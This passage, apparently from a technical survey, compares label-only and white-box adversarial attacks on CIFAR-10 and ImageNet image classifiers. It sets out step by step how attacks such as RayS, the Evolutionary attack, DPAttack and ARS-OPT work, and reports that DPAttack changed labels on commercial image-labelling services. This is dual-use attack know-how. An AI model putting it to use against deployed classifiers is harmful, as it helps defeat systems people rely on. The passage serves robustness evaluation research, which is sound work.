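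### Three CIFAR-10 defences with misleading PGD results

Chen and Gu found more cases among recent CIFAR-10 defences. Besides the Madry-style and TRADES networks, they tested three variants of adversarial training whose developers claimed the best robust accuracy at the time:

- Sensible Adversarial Training stops the attack on a training image as soon as it succeeds.
- Feature Scattering generates its training changes without using the class labels.
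- Adversarial Interpolation alters the labels as well as the images it trains on.

The test conditions were the same as before. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Attack | What it sees | Sensible | Feature Scattering | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | – | 91.9 | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| Sign-OPT | Labels | 88.2 | 87.1 | 84.2 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 66.6 | 70.0 | 70.5 |
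| RayS | Labels | 42.5 | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| SignHunter | Scores | 61.9 | 67.3 | 73.6 |
| Square Attack | Scores | 58.2 | 55.3 | 69.0 |
| PGD, 100 steps | Weights | 60.1 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| PGD with CW loss, 100 steps | Weights | 57.9 | 54.8 | 68.9 |

RayS left the lowest accuracy on all three networks. Accuracy under RayS was 10 to 22 points lower than under the better of the two white-box attacks and 18 to 28 points lower than under PGD with cross-entropy. Sampling error cannot account for gaps of that size. On the Adversarial Interpolation network, RayS found adversarial examples for 441 of the 910 correctly classified images, twice as many as the CW attack's 221.

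These results also change the ranking of the defences. Under PGD, all three look more robust than TRADES, which kept 56.3%, and Adversarial Interpolation is 19 points ahead of it. Under RayS, all three fall behind both TRADES at 57.3% and the Madry-style network at 54.0%. The average boundary distances RayS found were also shorter on the three newer networks, at 0.029 to 0.031, than on the older two, at 0.038 and 0.040.

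HopSkipJump alone would have been weak evidence of a problem with the white-box evaluation. It left less accuracy than PGD on two of the networks, by 4.8 points on one and only 0.4 on the other, and it never beat the CW attack. Sign-OPT left at least 84% accuracy on every network, which gave no sign of a problem. A label-only attack can expose a weak white-box evaluation only if it searches well enough to find the errors itself.

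### Was the loss function to blame?

Chen and Gu attribute RayS's advantage to what each attack optimises. PGD increases a loss that is only a surrogate for a change of label, and the image with the higher loss can be further from being misclassified.

Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.50 on two altered images. On the first, a single wrong class has 0.49, while on the second, nine wrong classes have about 0.06 each. Both images have a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, but the first is nearly misclassified. Chen and Gu say that similar examples exist for the CW loss. RayS avoids this problem because it compares distances to the decision boundary, and a shorter distance is always better for the attack.

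The table offers some evidence that the choice of loss mattered more than access to the weights. PGD and SignHunter both use cross-entropy, and their results are within about three points of each other on every network, although PGD uses the weights and SignHunter only the scores. PGD with the CW loss and Square Attack both use the margin, and their results are within half a point of each other. On Feature Scattering, changing PGD's loss from cross-entropy to the margin lowers accuracy by 15.6 points.

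A stronger test is to keep the gradients and change the objective. If the surrogate loss was the problem, a gradient attack with a better objective should do as well as RayS. Croce and Hein report results for such attacks on what appear to be the same three networks. The table gives their results, in percent, for the full test set at a limit of 8/255, and repeats those for RayS.

| Attack | Sensible | Feature Scattering | Interpolation |
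|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.64 | 64.42 | 71.40 |
| APGD, logits-ratio loss, any wrong class | 48.41 | 48.96 | 49.40 |
| RayS (1,000 images, limit 0.031) | 42.5 | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| FAB, any wrong class | 38.88 | 40.84 | 40.36 |
| APGD, logits-ratio loss, each wrong class in turn | 35.93 | 37.29 | 37.54 |
| AutoAttack | 34.22 | 36.64 | 36.45 |

Gradient attacks eventually lowered the network's accuracy well below the level RayS reached. APGD with the logits-ratio loss came within six points of RayS, and attacking each wrong class in turn lowered accuracy by about another 12 points. On the original Madry weights, the same change lowered accuracy by only 1.75 points.

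A likely reason is that an attack on "any wrong class" pushes towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, and on these networks that is often not the class with the nearest boundary. An attack that targets each of the nine wrong classes always includes the one with the nearest boundary. It also uses more computation, with nine runs compared to the other version's five random restarts, but that alone is unlikely to account for a 12-point drop.

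FAB's results support the argument about distance. Like RayS, FAB minimises distance, and it beat the untargeted logits-ratio attack by 8 to 10 points on these three networks but by less than one point on the original Madry weights. HopSkipJump also minimises distance, but it left accuracy at 67% to 71%, so minimising distance is not enough without an efficient search.

The surrogate-loss explanation therefore holds up, with the qualification that gradient masking can depend on the loss as well as on the network. These networks do have useful gradients, but attacks that follow the gradients of cross-entropy or the untargeted margin miss many of the errors that attacks with other objectives find. Croce and Hein's most extreme example is a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, which had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under the version that targets each class in turn.

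### How far RayS still overstated robustness

Accuracy under RayS was about 8 points higher than under AutoAttack on the Sensible and Feature Scattering networks, and about 10 points higher on Adversarial Interpolation. Test conditions explain part of this gap. Chen and Gu's samples were slightly easier than the full test set, with clean accuracies 0.4 to 1.3 points higher, and their slightly tighter perturbation limit accounts for perhaps half a point. After both corrections, RayS still overstated robust accuracy by at least six points on each network. The uncorrected gap was 4 to 7 points on the nine networks in the previous section, so RayS was, if anything, less accurate on these three, whose weaknesses it had helped to expose.

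RayS still came far closer to AutoAttack's results than the original evaluations did. The three defence papers had reported 57.23%, 60.6% and 68.7%, 23 to 32 points above AutoAttack's results. RayS revealed about two-thirds of that excess using only predicted labels.

Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in the same year. It has since made this use of RayS less necessary, because its four attacks include the objectives that work on these networks. A label-only attack is most useful when a defence makes several gradient attacks fail at once.

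### A defence on which RayS beat white-box AutoAttack

*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) compares defences that act on an already trained network when it classifies an image. One of them is SODEF, the Stable Neural ODE method from 2021, which passes the network's internal features through a differential equation designed to damp small disturbances. On CIFAR-10, the label-only attack RayS was more effective against SODEF than white-box AutoAttack was, and the paper takes this as evidence of gradient masking.

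A second test in the paper gave AutoAttack more steps and more random restarts, which lowered SODEF's accuracy by about nine points but hardly affected most of the other defences. RobustBench similarly lists a best known accuracy for a Stable Neural ODE network that is about seven points below its AutoAttack figure. The results from label queries, extra computation and borrowed adversarial images all indicate that AutoAttack's standard settings overstate SODEF's accuracy under attack.

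Some researchers now include a label-only attack when they test their own defence. *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) proposes a defence containing a sign function, which sets some of its gradients to zero. The evaluation therefore uses the label-only attack HopSkipJump alongside a version of PGD that replaces the sign function with a smooth approximation.

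### Lower than one white-box figure, never lower than the truth

The label-only attack RayS leaves the network with 46.9% accuracy on 1,000 images, while PGD leaves it with 75.3%. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the true value for those images is at most 46.9%, and PGD's figure is at least 28.4 points too high.

A white-box attack must have missed errors if a label-only attack leaves less accuracy, but it may also have missed many if the label-only attack leaves more. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* still treats the weaker results of Square Attack as a sign that gradients are not masked, although it also offers other evidence.

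The Sensible Adversarial Training network would have passed such a check. In Croce and Hein's tests, its accuracy was 61.30% under Square Attack and 56.64% under APGD with cross-entropy, but even the lower figure overstated its robust accuracy by at least 22 points.

In cryptography, security against an attacker who knows everything implies security against one who knows less. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) argue in *Beware the Black-Box* that this principle does not always hold in machine learning, because a defence can stop gradient attacks and still be open to attacks that don't use gradients. The principle does hold for attackers, since anyone with the weights can also run RayS, but it fails for particular attacks, because withstanding PGD does not show that a defence can withstand other attacks.

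An evaluator can therefore add a label-only attack to an ensemble of white-box attacks, and it can help even if its overall result is worse. On Schott and colleagues' standard digits network, the best single ℓ2 attack left 13% accuracy, while using the best attack for each image left 8%.

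## Accuracy against query count for sixteen CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models

Most of the results so far give a network's accuracy at one or two query budgets. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) plots accuracy against the number of queries for eight CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models. Two of its 15 attacks use only the predicted label: Boundary Attack, which walks at random along the decision boundary, and the newer Evolutionary attack. Both minimise ℓ2 distance, so all the benchmark's label-only results are in ℓ2.

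The CIFAR-10 models include a standard 56-layer ResNet, a network with Madry-style training, which the benchmark calls PGD-AT, and TRADES. The other five are defences of various kinds:

- Convex is a network trained to make robustness proofs possible.
- DeepDefense adds a penalty to the training loss to enlarge the ℓ2 distance to the nearest error.
- JPEG compresses each image before passing it to the standard ResNet.
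- Random self-ensemble, or RSE, adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions.
- ADP combines three networks trained to make different predictions.

The ImageNet models are a standard Inception v3, three networks with some form of adversarial training, two defences that compress or round the input, and two that randomise it.

### Two curves from one run

Let d_q(x) be the distance from image x to the closest misclassified image that an attack has found after q queries, with distance zero if the network was already wrong. Measured robust accuracy then depends on two budgets:

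ρ(ε, q) = the share of test images with d_q(x) > ε

The benchmark's first curve varies ε at a fixed number of queries, and its second varies the number of queries at a fixed ε. A label-only attack that minimises distance gives both curves in one run, because d_q(x) is known at every q. Attacks such as BIM work within a fixed limit, so Dong and colleagues searched for the smallest limit at which each one succeeds on each image.

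The query curve starts at the clean accuracy and, if the classifier is deterministic, never rises. If it is still falling at the last query, which a single accuracy figure would not show, more queries would have lowered the accuracy further. A flat stretch may mean that the attack has finished or that it has not yet come within ε of many images.

### The Evolutionary attack

The second label-only attack comes from Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*. It keeps one misclassified image and tries to improve it with one query per iteration:

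1. Draw Gaussian noise on a grid coarser than the image, with a separate variance for each grid value. Keep only some of the values, favouring those with a large variance, and set the rest to zero.
2. Enlarge the noise to the full image size by interpolation, and add a small move towards the original image x.
3. Submit the result. Keep it if the network misclassifies it and it is closer to x than the current image. Otherwise discard it.

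After each success the attack updates the variances. It keeps a running average p of the successful noise vectors z, in which older ones gradually lose weight:

p ← (1 − a)p + √(a(2 − a)) · z/σ

v_i ← (1 − b)v_i + b · p_i²

Here σ is the overall noise scale, v_i is the variance of grid value i, and a and b are small constants. If successful steps keep moving a grid value in the same direction, p_i and v_i both grow, and the attack then changes that value more often and by larger amounts. Boundary Attack does not use past steps in this way and samples all directions equally throughout.

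The coarse grid also helps by reducing the number of directions the attack has to explore. In the face-recognition experiments, the grid had 45 × 45 × 3 = 6,075 values, far fewer than the number of pixel values. Like the blocks in RayS, it relies on neighbouring pixels being useful to change together.

Step 2 needs the move towards x because random noise alone almost never brings the image closer. If the noise is a tenth as long as the current distance from x, it shortens that distance only about 0.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, and practically never on ImageNet. Even when the noise does bring the image closer, the label must still be wrong.

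*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (2026) describes a later variant that restores the full evolution strategy from which the attack was simplified. The variant tests a population of candidates in each round instead of one, so it needs many queries.

The face-recognition paper also shows why a benchmark should run more than one attack. On all three face networks in the untargeted tests, OPT, the predecessor of Sign-OPT, produced smaller distortions than Boundary Attack at 1,000 and 5,000 queries but larger ones at 10,000 and 100,000. On SphereFace, one of the three networks, Boundary Attack's distortion fell by a factor of 2.5 between 1,000 and 5,000 queries and by a factor of 13 between 5,000 and 10,000.

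### A long way to the limit

For the query curves, Dong and colleagues set ε to 1.0 on CIFAR-10, twice the usual ℓ2 limit. On ImageNet they divided each distance by √d, because the models take images of different sizes, and set the limit at √0.001. This limit equals an ordinary ℓ2 distance of 12.3 for a 224 × 224 image and 16.4 for a 299 × 299 image, the usual input size for Inception v3. Both distances are more than four times the usual limit of 3.0, so the benchmark is easier for the attacker than most of the tests described earlier.

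Both label-only attacks start from a much less favourable point, an image whose pixel values are drawn from a uniform distribution. Such a value differs from any fixed pixel value by a mean square of at least 1/12, so the starting distance on CIFAR-10 is about √(3,072/12) = 16 or more. The attack has to reduce this distance at least sixteenfold before an image counts as broken. If every accepted step reduced it by 1%, that would take 276 steps, and Boundary Attack uses several queries for each. On ImageNet the distance has to shrink about ninefold.

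An accuracy curve from these attacks should therefore start with a plateau that is unrelated to the network's robustness. The benchmark plots its label-only results and tabulates only ℓ∞ figures, but the distances in the HopSkipJump paper give an idea of how long the plateau lasts. Based on that paper's median distances for Boundary Attack, the standard ResNets would keep more than half their clean accuracy after 5,000 queries and less than half after 20,000, with a distance limit of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 12.3 on ImageNet. Those runs also started closer to the original image than the benchmark's did.

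The end of the curve depends more on the images. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a later benchmark, found that images far from the decision boundary take more queries to attack, whichever query-based method is used. The last images on which an attack succeeds against a standard network are therefore likely to be those farthest from the boundary, though white-box attacks would succeed on them too.

### The white-box results on the same models

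The table gives the benchmark's ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10, in percent, at a limit of 8/255. FGSM takes one gradient step and BIM takes 20. NES and NATTACK use the model's scores and up to 20,000 queries. NES estimates the gradient from small random probes, while NATTACK learns a distribution of changes that tend to cause errors. The last column gives the median ℓ∞ distance to an error under BIM.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | BIM | NES | NATTACK | Median distance |
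|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-56 | 92.6 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.002 |
| PGD-AT | 87.3 | 56.0 | 48.3 | 65.5 | 48.6 | 0.030 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 0.037 |
| Convex | 66.3 | 36.6 | 34.3 | 44.0 | 33.1 | 0.016 |
| DeepDefense | 79.7 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.001 |
| JPEG | 80.9 | 31.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.008 |
| RSE | 86.1 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 79.7 | 48.6 | 0.018 |
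| ADP | 94.1 | 56.0 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 2.4 | 0.008 |

The median distance at which BIM causes an error is 15 times as large on PGD-AT as on the standard network. The standard network's median of 0.002 is about half a step on the 255-step colour scale, so a typical image is very close to one that the network misclassifies.

With the same query limit, NES broke every image on the standard network but left PGD-AT with 17 points more accuracy than BIM did. Testing only the standard network would have missed this weakness. NATTACK matched BIM on both networks, so 20,000 queries that return scores were enough for a better search. BIM is not the strongest attack, since AutoAttack's accuracy figure for what is probably the same TRADES network is 3.7 points lower.

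These distances can be partly converted to ℓ2. For any change δ to a CIFAR-10 image,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √3,072 · ‖δ‖∞ ≈ 55 · ‖δ‖∞

On the standard network, a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.002 means that at least half the images have a misclassified point within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.11, well below the limit of 1.0.

The same conversion is much less conclusive for the adversarially trained networks, because its upper bounds on the median ℓ2 distance, about 1.7 for PGD-AT and 2.1 for TRADES, are both above the limit. The true distances may be much shorter, because BIM searched for changes with a small ℓ∞ norm, the kind that PGD-AT and TRADES were trained to resist.

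Dong and colleagues conclude that the robustness of adversarially trained models carries over to ℓ2. That may be right for CIFAR-10, but the digits network in the previous section is a reason for caution, since gradient attacks made its ℓ2 robustness look far greater than it was. The benchmark's white-box ℓ2 tests are also fairly short. Its Carlini and Wagner attack runs for 100 iterations for the curves against ε, and for at most 40 for the CIFAR-10 curves against attack strength. Brendel and colleagues ran the same attack for far longer. Even if a label-only curve in the benchmark ends near the white-box ℓ2 figure, both could be too high.

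### How two defences change places

The benchmark's main methodological finding is that the ranking of two defences can depend on the attack's settings. For example, under white-box ℓ∞ attacks, PGD-AT is 2.4 points more accurate than TRADES on clean images. At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, or 0.031, TRADES leads by 8.5 points under BIM, and it is still ahead at 0.05. At 0.15 PGD-AT is ahead again. The two curves therefore cross at least twice, and which model is more robust depends on how large a change the user is worried about. The second crossing matters less in practice, because 0.15 is nearly five times the usual limit.

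The number of attack steps can have a larger effect. Under FGSM, which takes one gradient step, ADP keeps 56.0% accuracy and Convex keeps 36.6%. Under BIM, which takes 20 steps with the same perturbation limit and norm, ADP keeps 12.2% and Convex keeps 34.3%, so ADP goes from 19 points ahead to 22 points behind.

When two networks' accuracy curves cross as ε grows, their true robust accuracies may cross too, because one network may protect more images than the other against small changes but fewer against larger ones. A crossing along the number of steps or queries instead means that the attack had made less progress on one of the networks, since each network's true robust accuracy at a given ε is fixed.

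At zero queries each network has its clean accuracy, so the standard ResNet starts 5.3 points above PGD-AT and 7.7 above TRADES. If the attack searches well, the ResNet should end far below both, so its curve must cross theirs. Anyone who stops the attack before then will find the standard network more robust than the adversarially trained ones. Boundary Attack's long plateau makes this mistake easier to make.

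A weak attack can also shrink the measured difference between two models without reversing it. TRADES is 8.5 points ahead of PGD-AT under BIM but only 1.2 points ahead under NES. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend publishing whole curves. This is good advice, although even a whole curve is poor evidence if the attack is weak.

### Why randomised defences look so good

On ImageNet, the most robust model under white-box attacks is FD, an adversarially trained ResNet-152 with layers that denoise its internal features. Under score-based and label-only attacks, the two randomised defences, R&P and RandMix, have the highest accuracy in most cases. R&P resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it. RandMix has a clean accuracy of only 52.4%, compared with 78.0% for the standard Inception v3.

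Dong and colleagues found that RSE likewise stands out on CIFAR-10 for its resistance to the label-only attacks. Such resistance can be misleading. In the ℓ∞ results, RSE has the highest accuracy of the eight models under NES, at 79.7%, but comes fourth under the white-box attack BIM, at 23.5%. For randomised models, the benchmark's white-box attacks average the gradient over the randomness, so noise that would distort a single gradient affects them much less.

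NES fails because it compares the network's outputs at two points only 0.002 apart, in units of its random direction, and divides the difference by 0.002. If noise inside the network shifts each output by 0.01, the estimated slope is off by about 7, which can easily exceed the real slope. NATTACK samples from a much wider distribution, so the same noise should affect it less. It lowers RSE's accuracy to 48.6%, still 25 points higher than under BIM.

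Label-only attacks have a different weakness. The Evolutionary attack accepts a new image after a single wrong label and never checks it again. If images just on the correct side of the boundary get a wrong label 1% of the time, the attack has a 63% chance of accepting at least one by mistake over 100 proposals on that side. It then continues from an image that the network usually classifies correctly, and most further proposals get the correct label. The benchmark scores the network's prediction on the returned image, so such a run will usually count as a success for the defence.

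PopSkipJump adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers with random answers. Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Gap*, ran it on 100 CIFAR-10 images with 20,000 queries and an ℓ2 limit of 3.0. RSE kept the correct label on 20% of the images, while an adversarially trained network kept it on 83%. White-box attacks rank the two in the same order. However, SurFree, a label-only attack designed for deterministic classifiers, reduced RSE to 19%, so allowing for noise may not be why PopSkipJump succeeded against RSE.

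The high accuracy figures in that study deserve little trust. Under PopSkipJump, a standard DenseNet-121 with no defence kept the correct label on about 47% of the images at six times the usual limit. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright had reported a median distance of 0.12 for HopSkipJump on the same architecture with the same number of queries. On ImageNet, an undefended ResNet-50 kept the correct label on 97% of the images at a limit of 21 after 40,000 queries. The attack evidently made little progress on many images. Its success on 80% of the images against RSE is good evidence that RSE is weak, apart from any errors that occurred by chance, but the 83% figure for the adversarially trained network could be far too high.

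Zimmer and colleagues also added random noise to every image that the undefended DenseNet received. Noise at a level of 0.05 raised the share of images surviving PopSkipJump from about 47% to 71%, but lowered clean accuracy from 95% to 82%. At a level of 0.07, survival fell back to 60% and clean accuracy fell to 65%. The noise does not change the network's weights, and an attacker who can read them can average over the noise. Zimmer and colleagues note that most randomised defences are ineffective against white-box attacks.

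## Attacks designed for small budgets, on standard and adversarially trained networks

Most of the label-only attacks described so far need thousands of queries to approach white-box results. Three later attacks are designed to speed up the search. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) shrinks the search space. ARS-OPT, the attack in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (December 2025), adds momentum to Sign-OPT. DPAttack (Liu and colleagues, January 2026) gives a RayS-style search a better starting direction. None of the three needs a substitute network, a second network whose gradients guide the search.

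### Searching a few hundred dimensions

The attack of Shukla and colleagues never looks for the decision boundary. It submits only images within the perturbation limit and stops as soon as one is misclassified. To choose the images it uses Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for problems in which each trial is expensive:

1. Draw five small random perturbations, each a grid of between 5 × 5 and 18 × 18 values per colour channel. Enlarge each to the size of the image and query the network. The outcome is 0 if the label changes and −1 if it does not.
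2. Fit a Gaussian process to the outcomes. This statistical model gives a predicted outcome, with an uncertainty, for every perturbation not yet tried.
3. Submit the perturbation z with the largest expected improvement, E[max(h(z) − h*, 0)], where h(z) is its unknown outcome and h* is the best outcome so far. Then return to step 2.

For ℓ∞ attacks, enlarging the grid repeats each value over a square of pixels, which keeps the largest change the same. For ℓ2 attacks, the grid holds low-frequency Fourier coefficients, and the transform back to pixels preserves Euclidean length. On ImageNet, the search has at most 972 dimensions instead of about 150,000.

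Every outcome before the first success is −1, so the model cannot be used to identify more promising regions, only to steer the search away from perturbations close to those already tried. Much of the saving should therefore come from the small search space, and Shukla and colleagues' tests on a 50-layer ResNet support this. With 1,000 queries and an ℓ2 limit of 20, the attack succeeded on 67% of images using Fourier coefficients and on 33% using the same number of random vectors. Restricting Sign-OPT to low frequencies raised its success rate from 44% to 56%.

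The attack gains little from a larger query budget. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, it succeeded on 67% of the images on the same ResNet, and its successes took 46 queries on average. With that average, at most a tenth of the successes can have taken more than 460 queries, so the second half of the budget added at most about seven percentage points to the success rate. Many of the remaining images may have no adversarial example coarse enough for the grid.

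Shukla and colleagues report that their Bayesian attack succeeds two to ten times as often as earlier attacks, but their ℓ∞ comparison includes only OPT and Sign-OPT, which minimise ℓ2 distance. RayS did better than the Bayesian attack at 1,000 queries, breaking 89.5% of images on a 50-layer ResNet at the same limit in tests by Liu and colleagues. But at 100 queries RayS had broken 25%, while the Bayesian attack's average of 46 queries implies at least 36%.

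In Shukla and colleagues' ℓ2 tests, HopSkipJump did worse than its developers had reported. With 1,000 queries, it succeeded on 15% of images within a distance of 10, whereas the reported median distance of 9.75 at that budget implies about 50%. The Bayesian attack succeeded on 37%, which is better than HopSkipJump's result in these tests but below the roughly 50% implied by the original report.

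### Momentum for Sign-OPT

Sign-OPT estimates the gradient of g, the distance to the boundary along a direction w, and turns w the opposite way. Each estimate is poor, and the attack discards it after one step. ARS-OPT also keeps a second vector, m, which accumulates past estimates. Each iteration starts from a "lookahead" direction between the two:

w̃ = (1 − α)w + αm

The attack estimates the gradient's direction at w̃ from the signs of q probes at right angles to one another. Call this estimate v, scaled to length one. It then measures the actual slope s of g along v, which takes binary searches, and updates both vectors:

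w_next = w̃ − (1/L) · s · v

m_next = m − (ζ/α) · C · s · v, with C = d / ( (2/π)(q − 1) + 1 )

Here L limits how quickly the slope of g can change, and the convergence analysis determines α and ζ.

On average, s · v captures very little of the true gradient, so the factor C scales it up. With 200 probes on a 224 × 224 image, C is about 1,180. This scaling makes the estimate correct on average but also multiplies the noise. Because m adds up many such estimates, some of the noise cancels, while any recurring direction builds up.

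For an idealised version of the attack, the paper proves that the gap to the best possible distance shrinks as 1/T² after T iterations, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex, but g cannot be convex for a real network because it depends only on the direction of w, and a convex function with that property has to be constant. The proof therefore explains why momentum might help but does not guarantee that it does.

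ARS-OPT's measured advantage over Sign-OPT depends on the network. On Swin, an ImageNet transformer, ARS-OPT's mean ℓ2 distance after 10,000 queries was 7.2, compared with 9.9 for Sign-OPT. On Inception-v4, a convolutional network, it was 9.3, slightly worse than Sign-OPT's 8.8. Drawing the probes from a smaller search space, a 3 × 56 × 56 grid, helped more, reducing ARS-OPT's mean distance to 4.0 on Swin and 3.9 on Inception-v4.

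QEBA, a 2020 variant of HopSkipJump that draws its probes from a smaller space, had already achieved much of this reduction in queries. On Inception-v4, it reached a mean distance of 8.1 with 4,000 queries, while HopSkipJump was still at 11.7 after 10,000. QEBA's final mean distance was slightly smaller than that of the reduced version of ARS-OPT on Inception-v4, at 3.7, but much larger on Swin, at 7.0.

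### A better starting direction for RayS

RayS starts by brightening the whole picture evenly. DPAttack computes a better start from the image alone, before sending any queries:

1. Cut the image into small square blocks and apply a discrete cosine transform to each, as JPEG compression does. This splits a block into patterns of increasing frequency.
2. For each frequency, measure how much its coefficient varies from block to block.
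3. Draw random noise that is strongest at the frequencies that vary most, transform it back to pixels and keep only the signs.

The premise is that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images. Liu and colleagues found correlations of 0.81 to 0.93 between sensitivity and variation on ViT-B-32, a transformer. On ResNet-50 the correlation was above 0.9 for the two colour channels but only 0.03 for brightness, so the premise has less support there. The starting direction still worked well on ResNet-50. The boundary was at an average distance of 0.078 along it, compared with 0.518 along RayS's starting direction.

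DPAttack also divides the image differently from RayS. A RayS block may contain both right and wrong signs, so reversing it corrects some and makes others wrong. If 300 of a block's 588 signs are wrong, reversing the whole block still leaves 288 wrong, an improvement of only 12. DPAttack instead reverses runs, which are unbroken stretches where the starting direction has the same sign, and it begins with large groups of them. An ImageNet image has about 6,000 to 20,000 runs, depending on the block size. To compare two candidates, DPAttack uses rough distance checks similar to those in ADBA, an earlier refinement of RayS.

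Liu and colleagues tested the two changes, a new start and a new search, separately and together with 500 queries. On ViT-B-32, the success rate was 75.5% with ADBA's start and search, 77.0% with the new start alone, and 85.5% with both changes. On an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, ADBA's start and search succeeded on 45.0% of images. The new start alone lowered this rate to 37.0%, while both changes together gave 50.5%.

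The gain on standard networks is largest at the smallest query budgets. With ten queries, a version of DPAttack with a fixed block size succeeded on 37% of images on ResNet-50, while RayS succeeded on 2%. Commercial services seem similarly vulnerable. On image-labelling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, the version that chooses a block size for each image changed the label of 75% to 100% of images within a perturbation limit of 0.05, using about 20 queries on average.

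### Results on standard networks

The table gives attack success rates on images that the networks first classified correctly. Brackets show the number of queries when a result's budget differs from the column's. The DPAttack results are for the version that chooses a block size for each image, because Liu and colleagues picked the other version's fixed size by its success rate. The last column gives white-box results from the earlier sections if those tests used what appears to be the same network and an equal or tighter limit.

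| Network | Norm and limit | Attack | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | | | | | |
| MNIST, small CNN | ℓ∞, 0.3 | Bayesian | 90% | – | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, small CNN | ℓ∞, 0.05 | Bayesian | 70% | – | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | DPAttack | 98.5% | 100% (3,000) | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | DPAttack | 97% | 100% (4,000) | – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | Bayesian | 67% | – | 100% |
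| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | DPAttack | 97.5% | 100% (3,000) | 100% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | Bayesian | 44% | – | 100% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | DPAttack | 87% (500) | – | 100% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | Bayesian | 78% | – | – |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-32 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | DPAttack | 92.5% | 100% | – |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | DPAttack | 98.5% | 100% (2,000) | – |
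| ImageNet, five others | ℓ∞, 0.05 | DPAttack | 62–91% (500) | – | – |
| ObjectNet, CLIP ViT-H-14 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | DPAttack | 78.5% | 92.5% (6,000) | – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 5 / 10 / 20 | Bayesian | 20% / 37% / 67% | – | Median distance 0.11 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | ℓ2, 5 / 10 / 20 | Bayesian | 11% / 23% / 40% | – | – |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | ℓ2, 5 / 10 / 20 | Bayesian | 24% / 43% / 72% | – | – |
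| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 5 | DPAttack | 44.5% | 63.5% (5,000) | Median distance 0.11 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | ℓ2, 5 | DPAttack | 44% | 66.5% (5,000) | – |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-32 | ℓ2, 5 | DPAttack | 38.5% | 62% (5,000) | – |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | ℓ2, mean distance | ARS-OPT | 46.6 (2,000) | 9.3 | – |
| ImageNet, Swin | ℓ2, mean distance | ARS-OPT | 41.9 (2,000) | 7.2 | – |
| ImageNet, CLIP ViT-L/14 | ℓ2, about 12 | ARS-OPT | 16% (2,000) | 31% | – |
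| **Adversarially trained** | | | | | |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | ℓ∞, not stated | DPAttack | 21% | – | – |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 0.03 | DPAttack | 27% | – | – |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | DPAttack | 48.5% | – | – |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 0.08 | DPAttack | 73% | – | – |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 0.10 | DPAttack | 86.5% | – | – |

On standard networks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, attacks with better search do almost as well as white-box attacks. With 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, DPAttack breaks 97.5% of images and RayS breaks 89.5%. The difference is larger on ViT-B-32, where DPAttack breaks 92.5% with 1,000 queries and RayS breaks 71%, but by 10,000 queries they reach 100% and 99%. On the larger CLIP model, which learned from images and their captions, DPAttack needs 40,000 queries to break every image.

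DPAttack's ℓ2 results suggest how it would perform at a limit nearer the usual 4/255. The attack changes every colour value by the same amount, so an ℓ2 length of 5 on a 224 × 224 image corresponds to about 0.013 per value, or 3.3/255. At that limit, it succeeded on 44.5% of the images on ResNet-50 with 1,000 queries and 63.5% with 5,000. If the network's clean accuracy is 76%, its measured robust accuracy with 1,000 queries is still about 42%. At 4/255 it would be somewhat lower, but probably still tens of points above the white-box result.

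The ℓ2 gap also remains large. On ResNet-50, after 5,000 queries, DPAttack fails on more than a third of images at an ℓ2 limit of 5.0, while DeepFool's median distance is 0.11. ARS-OPT's mean distances after 10,000 queries still exceed the usual limit of 3.0, even in the reduced search space.

On the smaller CLIP model, ARS-OPT leaves 69% of images unbroken after 10,000 queries. With the same budget and limit, a version guided by two substitute networks leaves 21% unbroken. At least 48 percentage points of the model's apparent robustness under ARS-OPT therefore come from the attack's slow search.

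### Results on adversarially trained networks

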